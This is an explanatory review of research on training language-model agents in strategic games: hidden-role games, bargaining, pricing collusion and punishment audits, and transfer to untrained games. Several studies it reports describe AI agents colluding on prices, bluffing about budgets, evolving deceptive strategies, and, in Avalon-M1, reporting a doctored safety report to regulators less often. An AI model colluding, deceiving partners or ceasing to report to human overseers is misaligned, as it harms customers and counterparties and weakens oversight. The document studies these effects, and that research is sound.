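Rewards are harder to learn from in games where players hide which side they are on. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves, and the others try to identify them and vote them out. In Avalon, hidden evil players try to sabotage missions that the group votes on. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play one seat in such games while frozen models played the rest. The reward was 1 if the model's side won and 0 if it lost.

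Learning was unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked near 0.88 and ended near 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only about 0.25 over the run. One Night Werewolf, a shorter version with a single vote, showed no lasting improvement. Training went best in Secret Hitler, where elections and policies leave a public record of who did what, and the reward ended at about 0.63. The model's role changed from game to game, so some of the swings in reward may reflect easier and harder roles.

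Rewards for specific skills worked much better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for working out which side each Avalon player was on, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. Three other models gained 6 to 11 percentage points. When the reward directly measured influence on votes, the share of Avalon team votes that matched the trained model's preferred outcome rose by 11 to 21 percentage points.

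The Assassin in Avalon is an exception. If the evil side fails to win through missions, the Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin, a good player who has secret information. A model that always played this role improved steadily when trained only on the win-or-lose reward. Its messages became shorter, often just brief agreement, and it concentrated its effort on the final choice. The result depended largely on that choice, so the model could learn which decision mattered.

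Zhang and colleagues then trained all the players on one side together, rewarding them for reading and influencing others but not for winning. The players' win rate in six-player Werewolf still rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent responds to payoffs, since these agents might play the same way if losing earned a higher payoff than winning.

### Why sparse and delayed rewards push weakly

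Suppose a better way of arguing raises an agent's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Each game's result is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it takes about 800 games with each way of arguing for the difference to reach twice its standard error. By contrast, a tactic that gets the cologne for $5 less adds 5/32.76, or 0.15, to the reward in every deal. If rewards otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 14 deals with each tactic are enough.

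The delay between a message and the game's final result makes the problem worse. A Werewolf game contains many messages and votes, most of them by other players. A good accusation on the first day may not lead to a win because someone else votes badly on the third. The final result alone therefore provides little basis for determining which of the agent's messages deserve credit.

Another difficulty is that methods such as GRPO, which compare several attempts at the same situation, learn nothing when all the attempts receive the same reward. If an agent wins 10% of the time and makes eight attempts, there is a 43% chance that it loses all eight and receives the same reward for each.

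This affects how close an agent gets to the best policy before training stops, but not the best policy itself, which in the anchored formula depends on average payoffs, however noisy they are. An agent that has learned little from its rewards stays near its anchor, as if λ were larger than the value its developers chose. Retaliation several rounds after a betrayal is one such delayed signal. In Trust-and-Split, players received a score every round, which made the loss from retaliation easier to trace.

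### One deal at a time

All the bargaining agents trained on single deals. Liu and colleagues' buyer negotiates for one product over at most six turns, then starts again with a seller that has no record of the previous conversation. Bergemann and colleagues' agents trade one item, and Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers agree on one contract. The seller with several buyers makes one sale, and the buyers can't see each other's conversations, so the seller can't acquire a reputation even within an episode. Lewis and colleagues' agents divided one set of items at a time. All the agents trained with partners whose weights were frozen.

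An agent can learn restraint even when its partners are frozen. Piche and colleagues' learner came to cooperate with a frozen partner that retaliated, because there were later rounds in which it could do so. In these bargaining games, a seller can refuse a greedy offer, and the buyer learned from such refusals to be less greedy, but a seller cannot punish a buyer later for bluffing. Agreements also take effect automatically, so an agent cannot promise delivery and then keep the goods, which is the kind of cheating that deposits and threats are meant to deter.

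Hidden-role games come slightly closer because lying can hurt a player later in the game. A Werewolf player caught lying on the first day, for example, may lose the vote on the second. But Zhang and colleagues did not test whether this risk made the trained models lie less, and in their win-or-lose experiments each game was separate and the other players' models were frozen.

A small extension of the cologne experiment would directly test the buyer's restraint. The same buyer and seller could trade ten times. After each deal, the seller would learn the buyer's true budget and refuse the next trade if the buyer had lied about it. A buyer that still falsely claimed $30 was its limit would save money on that deal but lose the surplus from the next one.

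## Whether trained pricing agents punish deviations

The bargaining agents traded once, so nobody could punish them later. Two firms selling similar products, however, face each other again every time they set prices. Either could gain for a while by undercutting the other, but the threat of a price war can deter both. Economists call this collusion, and customers pay higher prices because of it.

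High prices alone don't show that an agent would punish a price cut, just as steady cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't show that a player would punish defection. To find out, a researcher has to force one agent to cut its price and watch how the other responds.

### A price war in numbers

Most of the experiments below use the same game. Two firms make similar products at a cost of $1 each and set their prices simultaneously every round. With prices p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells to this share of potential customers:

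exp(4(2 − p₁)) / [exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂)) + 1].

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. The formula gives these profits per 100 potential customers:

| Situation | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $1.473 | $1.473 | $22.30 |
| Highest joint profit | $1.925 | $1.925 | $33.75 |
| Firm 1 undercuts | $1.66 | $1.925 | $41.17 |
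| Firm 2 matches and both stay there | $1.66 | $1.66 | $29.25 |

At the competitive price, neither firm can earn more in the current round by changing its price alone. At the joint-profit price, a firm gains $7.42 in one round by undercutting to $1.66.

A short price war cancels that gain. With a discount factor of 0.95, one round at the competitive price costs the undercutter 0.95 × ($33.75 − $22.30), or $10.88. If both firms stay at $1.66 instead, the undercutter loses $4.50 a round before discounting, so it takes two rounds to cancel the gain. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that grim trigger can sustain high prices in equilibrium if firms are patient enough. Without any punishment, high prices are an equilibrium only if they are already one in the single-round game.

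### Q-learning agents that answer price cuts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning agents on this game. Each agent chose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous round's two prices. Its table therefore held 3,375 value estimates, one for each of the 15 prices after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. The agents chose at random at first and gradually stopped experimenting, typically over hundreds of thousands of rounds. In the main setting, average profits ended about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the joint maximum.

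When Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price for a round, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. The researchers interpreted this as temporary punishment followed by renewed cooperation. The effect of the discount factor supports their interpretation. Agents trained with a factor of 0.35 closed only 16% of the profit gap, and the coarse set of prices could account for most of that 16%.

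Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reproduced this pattern in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of pricing agents and forced one agent in each pair to cut its price for one round. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 946 pairs the cut was unprofitable overall for the agent that made it.

### Threat or incomplete learning

Agents may also charge high prices because they never learned that undercutting is profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices even among Q-learning agents that had no memory or were trained to maximize only current-round profit. The threat of retaliation can't be what keeps such agents from undercutting.

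Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied that those results depended on how the agents explored. The agents had started with very optimistic estimates and tried other prices only until the estimates fell to realistic levels. In a version of the game with identical products, memoryless agents that explored at random almost always ended at about $1.07, the lowest available price above the $1 cost. Agents that explored at random learned to charge high prices only if they had memory and a high discount factor, and those agents did punish forced price cuts.

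Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that rivals respond to price cuts but doubt that the response is a threat. They found that the agents also start price wars when a rival raises its price, which happened in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had reported the same behavior earlier. This finding doesn't rule out a threat, because a trigger strategy can respond to any departure from the agreed price.

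The return to high prices is weaker evidence of punishment than it looks. Once learning stops, each round's prices determine the next round's, so every pair eventually settles into a fixed price or a repeating cycle. In each of 914 pairs, all 225 possible starting points led to the same fixed price or cycle, so prices would recover from any disturbance. But this explains only why prices recover, and a price cut can still lose money before they do.

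A more serious problem is that the agents' retaliation deters a simple price cut but not a well-planned series of cuts. The forced cut lasts only one round, and then the agent returns to its usual policy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated what an agent could earn with the best possible plan against its partner's fixed policy, and found an average gain of 17.5%. The gain was still 10.4% in five pairs trained until their policies stabilized, as in the original experiment. Calvano and colleagues had found that both agents were playing best responses in about half their sessions, but according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, that check covered only single-step improvements.

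The agents' restraint also depended on their partner. When the researchers matched agents from different pairs without further learning, the average price fell from about $1.78 to $1.53. Against a grim-trigger partner that started out cooperating, 77% of the agents undercut within four rounds and never cooperated again. Because the agents remembered only one round and were no longer learning, they could not find out how a new partner would respond. They had learned to play with one particular partner, and a threat from any other had little effect on them.

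### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices without this long training, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that agents built on models such as GPT-4 kept prices above the competitive level. The researchers inferred punishment partly from a correlation between each firm's price and its rival's previous price. They also looked at what the agents wrote and how the agents behaved when restarted with implanted plans.

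The correlation is weak evidence, because a firm that only maximizes its current profit also lowers its price when its rival does. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b nearly the same prompt but told it that future profits didn't count. It had no reason to punish its rival, yet the correlation measure was 0.21, about twice the figure for GPT-4 with that prompt.

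### Forcing a cut in a copied market

Tran and Yu's audit copies a running market, including each agent's history, notes and random seeds, and changes one firm's price in the copy for a single round, usually by cutting it 10%. Suppose both firms charge $1.81 and one firm's price is cut to $1.63. If the rival charges $1.63 in the next round of the copy but $1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, a response of 1. A firm that maximizes only current profit would have a response of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. A response counts as punishment only if it exceeds that level and the cut does not raise the profit of the firm that made it.

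The audit also includes agents trained or instructed to maximize only the current round's profit, which shows how much of a response to a deviation doesn't depend on future profits. Another check multiplies all prices and costs by 10, much as Han and colleagues rescaled penalties in the prisoner's dilemma.

Tran and Yu tested whether the audit detects punishment by running it on agents known to punish. The measured response to a price cut was 1.3 for Q-learning agents and 1.72 for Qwen3-8B agents instructed to punish. The cut lost money in both cases.

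The audit was less reliable in a second market, where traders who know an asset's value can raise their joint profit by placing smaller orders. The audit detected punishment when traders told to punish could see each other's orders. But when they saw only the total, which included random orders from other people, they often punished by mistake and showed no significant response to a real deviation.

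### What each training partner taught

Tran and Yu trained small language models, mostly Qwen3-0.6B, with GRPO in sessions of 16 rounds. The discount factor was 0.9, and training did not penalize drift from the original model. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself and forced a 10% price cut. The table gives gains over nine rounds as multiples of one round's competitive profit.

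| Training partner | Usual price with a copy | Copy's response to the cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | $1.50 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | $2.00 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Rival that cheats, first run | $2.00 | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| Rival that cheats, fifth run | $2.00 | 1.00 | +0.35 |

**Self-play taught the model to add a fixed markup.** The untrained model charged about $7.40 on average and earned little. After self-play, it almost always charged its cost plus 50 cents, which was close to the competitive price, and ignored its rival. When the researchers multiplied the currency by 10, raising the cost to $10, the model still added only 50 cents, although the competitive markup had risen to $4.73.

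**A tit-for-tat partner deterred the agent from undercutting but didn't teach it to punish.** The partner copied the agent's last price, so undercutting raised the agent's profits for one round and then lowered them. The agent learned to charge about the joint-profit price. An otherwise identical agent trained with a discount factor of zero undercut until it reached the competitive price, so the first agent kept its price up because of the later losses. In the trading market, too, agents trained against a punisher provoked it in at most 1.3% of rounds by the end, compared with 4.3% to 10.6% when the discount factor was zero.

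But the tit-for-tat-trained agent did nothing when its copy undercut it. Its training partner had never cut first, so the agent had never needed to respond to a cut. It also kept its own price at $2.00 against a copy that wouldn't have retaliated, which suggests that it was holding its price out of habit. Every training session ended after round 16 and the prompt gave the round number, yet the agent never learned to undercut in the last round, when retaliation was impossible.

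**The agent learned to match a cheating rival's price cuts, not punish them.** The rival normally charged the joint-profit price but, from round 3, cut it by 10% to 25% about half the time. The agent could respond to a cut by starting a price war, charging at least 10 cents less than both the rival's price and the competitive price. The rival would then stop cheating for ten rounds. Answering every cut this way would have earned the agent 5% more per session than matching the cuts. In nine runs, the agent never learned to do this. It learned to copy the rival's last price, which was immediately profitable because the rival soon returned to its high price.

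Copying can work as punishment when two such agents meet. In seven of the nine runs, the pair settled at $2.00, and in four of those a 10% cut lost money. In the other three, the firms took turns charging the lower price after the cut, so the cutter was cheaper every other round and came out ahead. The remaining two pairs fell to around cost or below. Even in the first run, cuts of 2% and 5% were profitable, partly because $2.00 is above the price that maximizes joint profit, and only larger cuts lost money. With so few runs, the true share that produce punishers could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

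Pairs trained against tit-for-tat and pairs from the first run against the cheater both charged $2.00 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. A regulator could not tell from their sales records that a 10% price cut makes money against one group and loses money against the other.

### Why the agents never learned the price war

The agents failed to learn the price war because they rarely tried it. In each run, the agent faced about 40,000 cuts and answered only 5 to 23 of them with a price war. Early in a session, a price war would have earned more than matching the cut, by about one round's competitive profit, so training would have reinforced it if it had happened more often. Larger models don't solve this, since untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters started price wars in at most 1.5% of their answers. A model can match a cut by copying a number from its prompt, but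 the price needed for a war doesn't appear there.

Q-learning agents, which try every price, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs but needed about 30 times as much experience. A language model's starting policy therefore limits which actions training can reinforce, even with no penalty for drifting from that policy.

Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the agent's answers with a price war and trained the agent as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs, the agent learned the tactic and used it in 30% to 58% of its own answers. But in three of them, it mostly started price wars only in situations like those in training. In the first run, a 20% cut from the joint-profit price set off a war that cost the cutter almost four rounds' competitive profit. The same cut from $2.00, the pair's usual price, led only to a matching cut and cost the cutter 0.74 rounds' competitive profit.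 In the third run, the agents started a war over a cut in round 3 but not over one in round 51, long after a training session would have ended.

### Untrained models and their written plans

Among the models that Tran and Yu tested without training, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, with an average response of 1.01. Even so, only two of its eight sessions settled at prices typical of a cartel.

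GPT-5.2 also gave the clearest evidence that punishment can depend on whether future profit matters to the agent. When its instructions said that only the current round's profit mattered, its response fell to 0.45, close to the 0.40 expected from a firm that maximizes current profit. Tran and Yu then restored one of the high-priced sessions, with the same prices, history and written plans, and changed only the sentence stating the goal. The response fell from about 1 to 0.40. A fixed habit of matching price cuts would not have changed with the goal, though they tested this with only four cuts in one session.

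The open-weight models showed nothing similar. Qwen3-32B's response to the most profitable one-round price cut was 0.51, somewhat more than that of a firm maximizing current profit, but its response was nearly the same, 0.48, when it was told to ignore the future. For six of seven pricing agents built on these models, multiplying the currency by 10 changed their prices relative to the competitive level. In the trading market, 2 of 140 tests on agents without instructions to punish found a significant response, about as many as chance would produce.

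The agents' writing was a poor predictor of their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and it did retaliate. Some open-weight agents mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but never retaliated. When Qwen3-8B traders could exchange messages, about 80% of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat and no trader responded to a deviation. Even GPT-5.2 didn't always follow its plan. In the restored session, the plan had the same instruction to match price cuts, but GPT-5.2 didn't fully follow it once future payoffs no longer counted.

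### Deterrence needs agents that punish

Agents can deter each other from cutting prices only if they respond to threats and also carry them out. Training against tit-for-tat, which punishes price cuts, taught an agent only to respond to threats. Tran and Yu put this agent in a market with one trained against the cheater. Both charged $2.00, so the market looked cooperative, but only the tit-for-tat-trained agent stood to lose by cutting its price. When it made a 10% cut, the other agent matched it, and the cut lost 0.49 times the competitive profit from one round. When the cheater-trained agent made the same cut, its rival ignored it, and the cut gained 0.40 times that profit.

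Agents may also become less ready to punish when deterrence succeeds. Tran and Yu took the agent from the first run against the cheater and trained it for another 50 updates against itself. The copies never undercut each other, so training never rewarded punishment. They still matched a forced cut at first, but returned to the high price sooner. A 10% cut, which had lost 0.18 before this training, gained 0.08 after it.

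Developers who want agents to punish each other for cheating therefore need to make some of them cheat during training, at varied prices and times, so that the others don't learn to punish cheating in only one situation. Automatically seizing a cheating agent's deposit doesn't require this training.

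## Whether game training changes behavior in untrained games

An AI agent that signs a supply contract or posts a bond will rarely face the exact game it trained on, so penalties will restrain it only if its responses to payoffs carry over to new games. But the pricing agents that learned to start price wars mostly started them in situations like those in training.

### Designing the test

A good test starts with one base model and makes two trained copies of it. Developers train the first copy on strategic games and the second, the control, for just as long on something else, such as programming. The original and both copies then play games that none of them trained on, while the experimenter varies the payoffs and penalties. Suppose the new game is a delivery contract with a forfeitable deposit, and the three versions honor it at these invented rates:

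| Version | Deposit too small | Deposit large enough | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| Trained on games | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| Trained on programming | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

The game-trained copy responds to the deposit far more than the original does. But training on programming also increased the response, so only 30 of the 50 points are specific to game training. An experimenter who tested only the small deposit would see cooperation fall from 70% to 30% and might conclude that game training had simply made the model selfish.

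As in the tests proposed earlier, the experimenter should also reword the contract without changing its incentives and force a breach that the partner overlooks. No known experiment combines all these parts, but each experiment below has some of them.

### Why a control matters

Ordinary training unrelated to games can change how a model plays them. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open-weight models at three stages of training. The base model had only learned to predict text, the second version had also learned from example answers, and the third had trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200-round games with a stated 99% chance of another round.

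The researchers made cooperation less attractive in four steps and fitted a line to the results. The table shows the fitted drop in cooperation from the first step to the last, averaged over the seven families.

| Game | What changed | Base | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Each player's return per token contributed fell from 0.8 to 0.4 | 2.9 points | 9.8 points | 10.5 points |
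| Volunteer's dilemma | The cost of volunteering rose from 12.5% to 87.5% of the benefit | 9.8 points | 10.2 points | 12.8 points |

In the public goods game, the response more than tripled. But as in the earlier public goods experiment, a lower return also made contributions less useful to the other players. The volunteer's dilemma is a cleaner test because one volunteer is enough to give everyone the benefit, and the experimenters changed only the cost of volunteering. There, the response grew by just 3 points.

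The later versions also cooperated less overall. At the highest return in the public goods game, the base models contributed 60% of the time and the final versions 42%. Without a control, a researcher could easily mistake a drop like this for an effect of game training.

Liu and colleagues also gave the models identical records of past play and told them either that this was the last round or that another round was 99% likely. In a game about sharing a limited resource, the prospect of more rounds raised restraint by 6 points in the base models and 25 points in the final versions. In the public goods game, it lowered the final versions' contributions by 4 points. When the models were told another round was likely, they were also told to maximize long-run points, so the prospect of more rounds alone may not explain either change.

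### Avalon-M1 and its shared reward

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed series of tests during multi-agent training, reported in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organization, in which one copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others. The copies share files and talk on a message board.

The model trained for 200 steps on 147 environments, most of them work tasks such as rebuilding software, solving scientific problems and analyzing investments. Only 13 were in the recreation and games category. For each task, the training algorithm added up all the agents' rewards and gave every agent the same credit. An agent therefore couldn't raise its own reward at another agent's expense, unlike the language models that learned to defect when each was trained on its own score.

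At ten checkpoints from step 50 to step 200, Zarov and colleagues had groups of agents play five cooperation games not used in training. In one version of the public goods game, players could punish each other. The table gives average contributions as a share of each agent's endowment.

| Training step | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
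| 50 | 49% | 94–97% | 47 points |
| 100 | 81% | 94–97% | 15 points |
| 150 | 31% | 94–97% | 65 points |
| 200 | 51% | 94–97% | 45 points |

Agents at every checkpoint contributed generously at first. From the step-150 checkpoint onward, their contributions fell during the game, and in 71% of runs nobody contributed in the final round, compared with 23% at step 100.

In the stag hunt, eight agents each choose between hunting a stag, which takes at least six of them, and catching a hare, which guarantees 4 tokens. The group does best if everyone hunts the stag. Between the first and last checkpoints, the share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. The share of agents whose reasoning mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% at step 50 to at least 96% from step 150 onward. Explicitly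 self-interested language appeared in 30% of the reasoning at step 50 and in 18% to 25% near the end.

The other three games changed in different ways:

- **Fishing from a shared stock.** Agents asked for 1.00 to 1.06 times the sustainable quota at every checkpoint, and the stock never collapsed.
- **Two rival teams.** Agents spent 56% of their tokens on harming the other team at step 50, about 2% at steps 150 to 165, and 10% to 12% from step 180. They kept more tokens for themselves and gave more to their own team, but never put more than 1% into a pool that benefited everyone.
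- **A crew short of air.** Two of eight agents had to leave, and die, for the other six to survive. Unnecessary deaths fell from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200. But at step 200, two of the 30 runs ended with six or seven agents still aboard when the air ran out, because most of the agents chosen by lot refused to go and nobody else volunteered. Nothing bound them to obey the lottery.

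### Payoffs, caution or something else

Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation became more conditional. It lasted when others could enforce it or when it benefited the agent within the episode, and declined when it depended on trust. The public goods results fit this conclusion between steps 100 and 150, when the gap between the two versions of the game grew from about 15 points to 65. But the gap was about the same at step 200 as at step 50, so the increased response to punishment did not last.

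The version with punishment also doesn't show why agents contributed. They may have expected to lose tokens for free riding, or they may have inferred from the mention of punishment that the group expected contributions. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by keeping the punishment stage but making each punishment remove zero tokens. Agents that compare payoffs should then contribute about as little as they do when there is no punishment stage.

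The training reward can't directly explain the collapse at step 150. Training rewarded the success of the whole group, and contributions to a public goods game raise the group's total, so an agent that had adopted this objective would contribute everything with or without punishment. The agents learned to work together on tasks but did not apply the same objective in this game.

An agent can be payoff-responsive without using self-interested language. An agent that reasons about a guaranteed 4 tokens is reasoning about its payoff, whether or not it calls this self-interest.

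Caution explains the agents' choices in the stag hunt well, and it can be more profitable than hunting stag. If each of the other seven agents chose stag independently 56% of the time, at least five of them would do so in only 34% of rounds. If a failed hunt pays nothing, a successful one would then have to pay almost 12 tokens for stag to beat the guaranteed 4 from hare on average. But groups at the last checkpoint succeeded in about half their rounds, twice as often as they would if agents chose independently, which suggests that some groups kept hunting together while others gave up. One agent at step 180 chose hare in the first round, then cited that round's failed hunt as a reason to choose hare again.

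So the agents' choices may have been reasonable responses to each other's doubts, but that doesn't explain why the doubts grew. Nobody varied the payoffs, either. Doubling the reward for a successful hunt would show whether the later agents were weighing that reward against the risk or had come to prefer any option described as guaranteed.

In public goods games, by contrast, an agent normally earns more by keeping its tokens, whatever the others do. Contributions could have fallen because agents attended more to that advantage over time, especially in the last round. Agents could also have been matching each other's cuts, as Liu and colleagues note that people do in similar experiments.

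The agents did not become generally willing to trade principles for rewards. In a separate safety test, agents playing engineers lost a bonus if they refused to sign a doctored safety report. At least 99% refused at every checkpoint. The share who also reported it to the regulator fell from 68% at step 50 to 36–38% at steps 165–170, then recovered to 53% by step 200. In two other safety tests, reporting to humans fell almost to zero and stayed there. Zarov and colleagues suggest this may be because training never rewarded agents for reporting to outsiders, but they did not test this explanation.

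The first checkpoint is step 50, so the experiment has no result from before reinforcement learning. It also has no matching model trained to work alone. The time limit, batch size and mix of environments changed during the run, and any of these changes could have contributed to the peak at step 100 or the fall after it.

### Transfer of skill and transfer of motive

An agent could carry over skills from game training, such as planning ahead, predicting an opponent or calculating an expected payoff. It could also carry over motives, meaning what it uses those skills to achieve. A model might get better at working out that breaching a contract will cost its owner $5,000 without becoming less willing to breach it.

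In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence that skill transfers. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, through self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and Mini Hanabi (a card game in which the players share one score). The algorithm assigned credit to individual turns and compared each player's results only with those of others in the same role, so that the advantage of moving first in tic-tac-toe, for example, wasn't mistaken for good play.

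The researchers then tested the model on a harder variant of each game. After training on all three, it scored 28.7% better on Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game, and 22.9% better on Simple Hanabi. A model trained only on tic-tac-toe, a competitive game, also improved at Mini Hanabi, a cooperative one. The skill that transferred is therefore probably useful in both kinds of game, and Yuan and colleagues suggest it is turn-based planning.

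When several copies of the model debated or divided the work, scores on mathematics and science benchmarks also rose, by 3.5% on average. A single copy's average score rose from 60.7% to 62.8%, but its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 39.4% to 34.8%.

None of the six games tests deterrence. In tic-tac-toe and poker, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no cooperation to protect. In Hanabi, neither player can gain by betraying the other.

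In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to encourage transfer by giving less credit for wins that relied on game-specific reasoning, such as "King beats Queen". A language model judged the reasoning in each game, and reasoning that listed the possible cases and calculated their expected values kept its full credit. This may have given the model practice in comparing payoffs, but the researchers tested it only on mathematics, general reasoning and programming, not on other games. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, rose from three correct answers to six.

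Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing transfer between strategic games. They used a form of opponent shaping to train two models on a cooperative guessing game and on Taboo, in which one player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. They tested the models on seven untrained games, including auctions, dividing money and the diner's dilemma, in which friends who split a bill are each tempted to order an expensive meal.

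The average of the seven scores rose from 51.5 to 60.1 for Llama-3-8B and from 57.7 to 64.3 for Qwen3-14B. (The paper prints 51.5 as the untrained Qwen average, but that doesn't match the seven scores it lists.)

As a control, the researchers also fine-tuned the same models on examples of two guessing games that need little thought about an opponent. For Llama, these examples raised the average to 55.2 and 53.4, compared with 57.2 for examples of the two strategic games, so much of Llama's improvement didn't depend on strategic content. For Qwen, the guessing games lowered the average to about 55, while the strategic games raised it to 61.0. The control is only partial because no model was trained on the guessing games with reinforcement learning.

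Llama's score in the diner's dilemma rose from 69.6 to 98.4 with the full method, but it also reached 91.3 after examples of one of the guessing games. Wang and colleagues treat higher scores as better play and do not report whether the models ordered cheap meals more or less often, so the result can't show whether training changed the models' willingness to cooperate.

Tactics can also carry over without any change to a model's weights. According to *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that revised their strategies after competing in a bidding game became more deceptive. Their deceptive strategies worked in new tasks, while honest ones often failed outside the setting where the agents had developed them. Deceptive strategies can be useful for many purposes, so the fact that they carry over doesn't show whether the agents would stop deceiving if deception lowered their payoffs.

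### Teaching the payoff-maximizing model directly

Developers can train a model on the choices a payoff-maximizing player would make, without having the model play any games. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, writing 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. Each example had different payoffs and included a worked calculation of the most profitable choices.

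They then tested the model on that dilemma and on two untrained games. In the trust game, one player can invest with another, who then either returns a share or keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split, and if the other player rejects it, both get only 10 points. The table gives averages over six payoff settings in each game, with no repeated play.

| Choice | Payoff-maximizing player | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after |
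|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperate after the partner cooperates | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Trust game: return a share | 0% | 95% | 55% |
| Ultimatum game: accept the smaller share | 100% | 92% | 56% |

The training worked perfectly for this choice in the dilemma, partly carried over to the trust game, and made the model choose worse in the ultimatum game. When the smaller share was 15 points, the trained model always rejected it and got 10 points instead. Before training, it had accepted that offer 54% of the time. The model seems to have learned to be less accommodating, which raises its payoff in the first two games and lowers it in the third.

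In the trust game, the trained model responded to payoffs in the wrong direction. It returned a share 33% of the time when it could have earned 80 points by keeping everything, and 77% of the time when it could have earned 90. The investor's loss was also larger in the second case, so the model may have been responding to that.

Even in the dilemma, the model always cooperated when moving first and always defected when moving second, at all six payoff settings. Defecting second is correct whatever the payoffs, but the first move should depend on them. Under the assumption used in the training examples, partners cooperate 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% after defection. With payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, cooperating first then earns 0.28 × 45 + 0.72 × 10 = 19.8 points on average, while defecting first earns 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 15 = 23.3. By the same calculation, cooperating first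 earns more in only one of the six settings.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the habit came from their choice of examples. To distinguish this agent from other types, they had included many examples in which cooperating first was the right answer. The model apparently learned the usual answer instead of the calculation that produced it, like the video game agents that ran to the end of the level because the coin had always been there.

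A second version of GPT-4o, trained to give equal weight to its own payoff and to what would happen if everyone acted as it did, was more responsive to the dilemma's payoffs. In five settings, it always cooperated after its partner cooperated, but it did so only 32% of the time in the setting where mutual cooperation had the lowest payoff. For this agent, the right response to cooperation depends on the payoffs, so using them helped it match its training examples.

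The researchers also put the agents in the pricing game from the previous section. With a prompt that emphasized long-run profit, the payoff-trained agents charged more than the competitive price but less than the original GPT-4o, which charged close to the price that maximizes joint profit. With a prompt that encouraged undercutting, their prices scattered around the competitive level. Fine-tuning on the dilemma affected behavior in a very different repeated game, though the researchers ran each combination only three times. They did not force a price cut to see whether the other agent would punish it.

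OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, reasoning models without this fine-tuning, played closer to payoff maximization in the one-shot games. They almost never cooperated in the dilemma or the trust game, and they accepted low offers in the ultimatum game. Those choices maximize the second player's payoff at every payoff setting in the test, so a model could make all of them without comparing payoffs. A model would have to compare payoffs to choose correctly in a repeated version with a deposit set first just below the break-even amount and then just above it.
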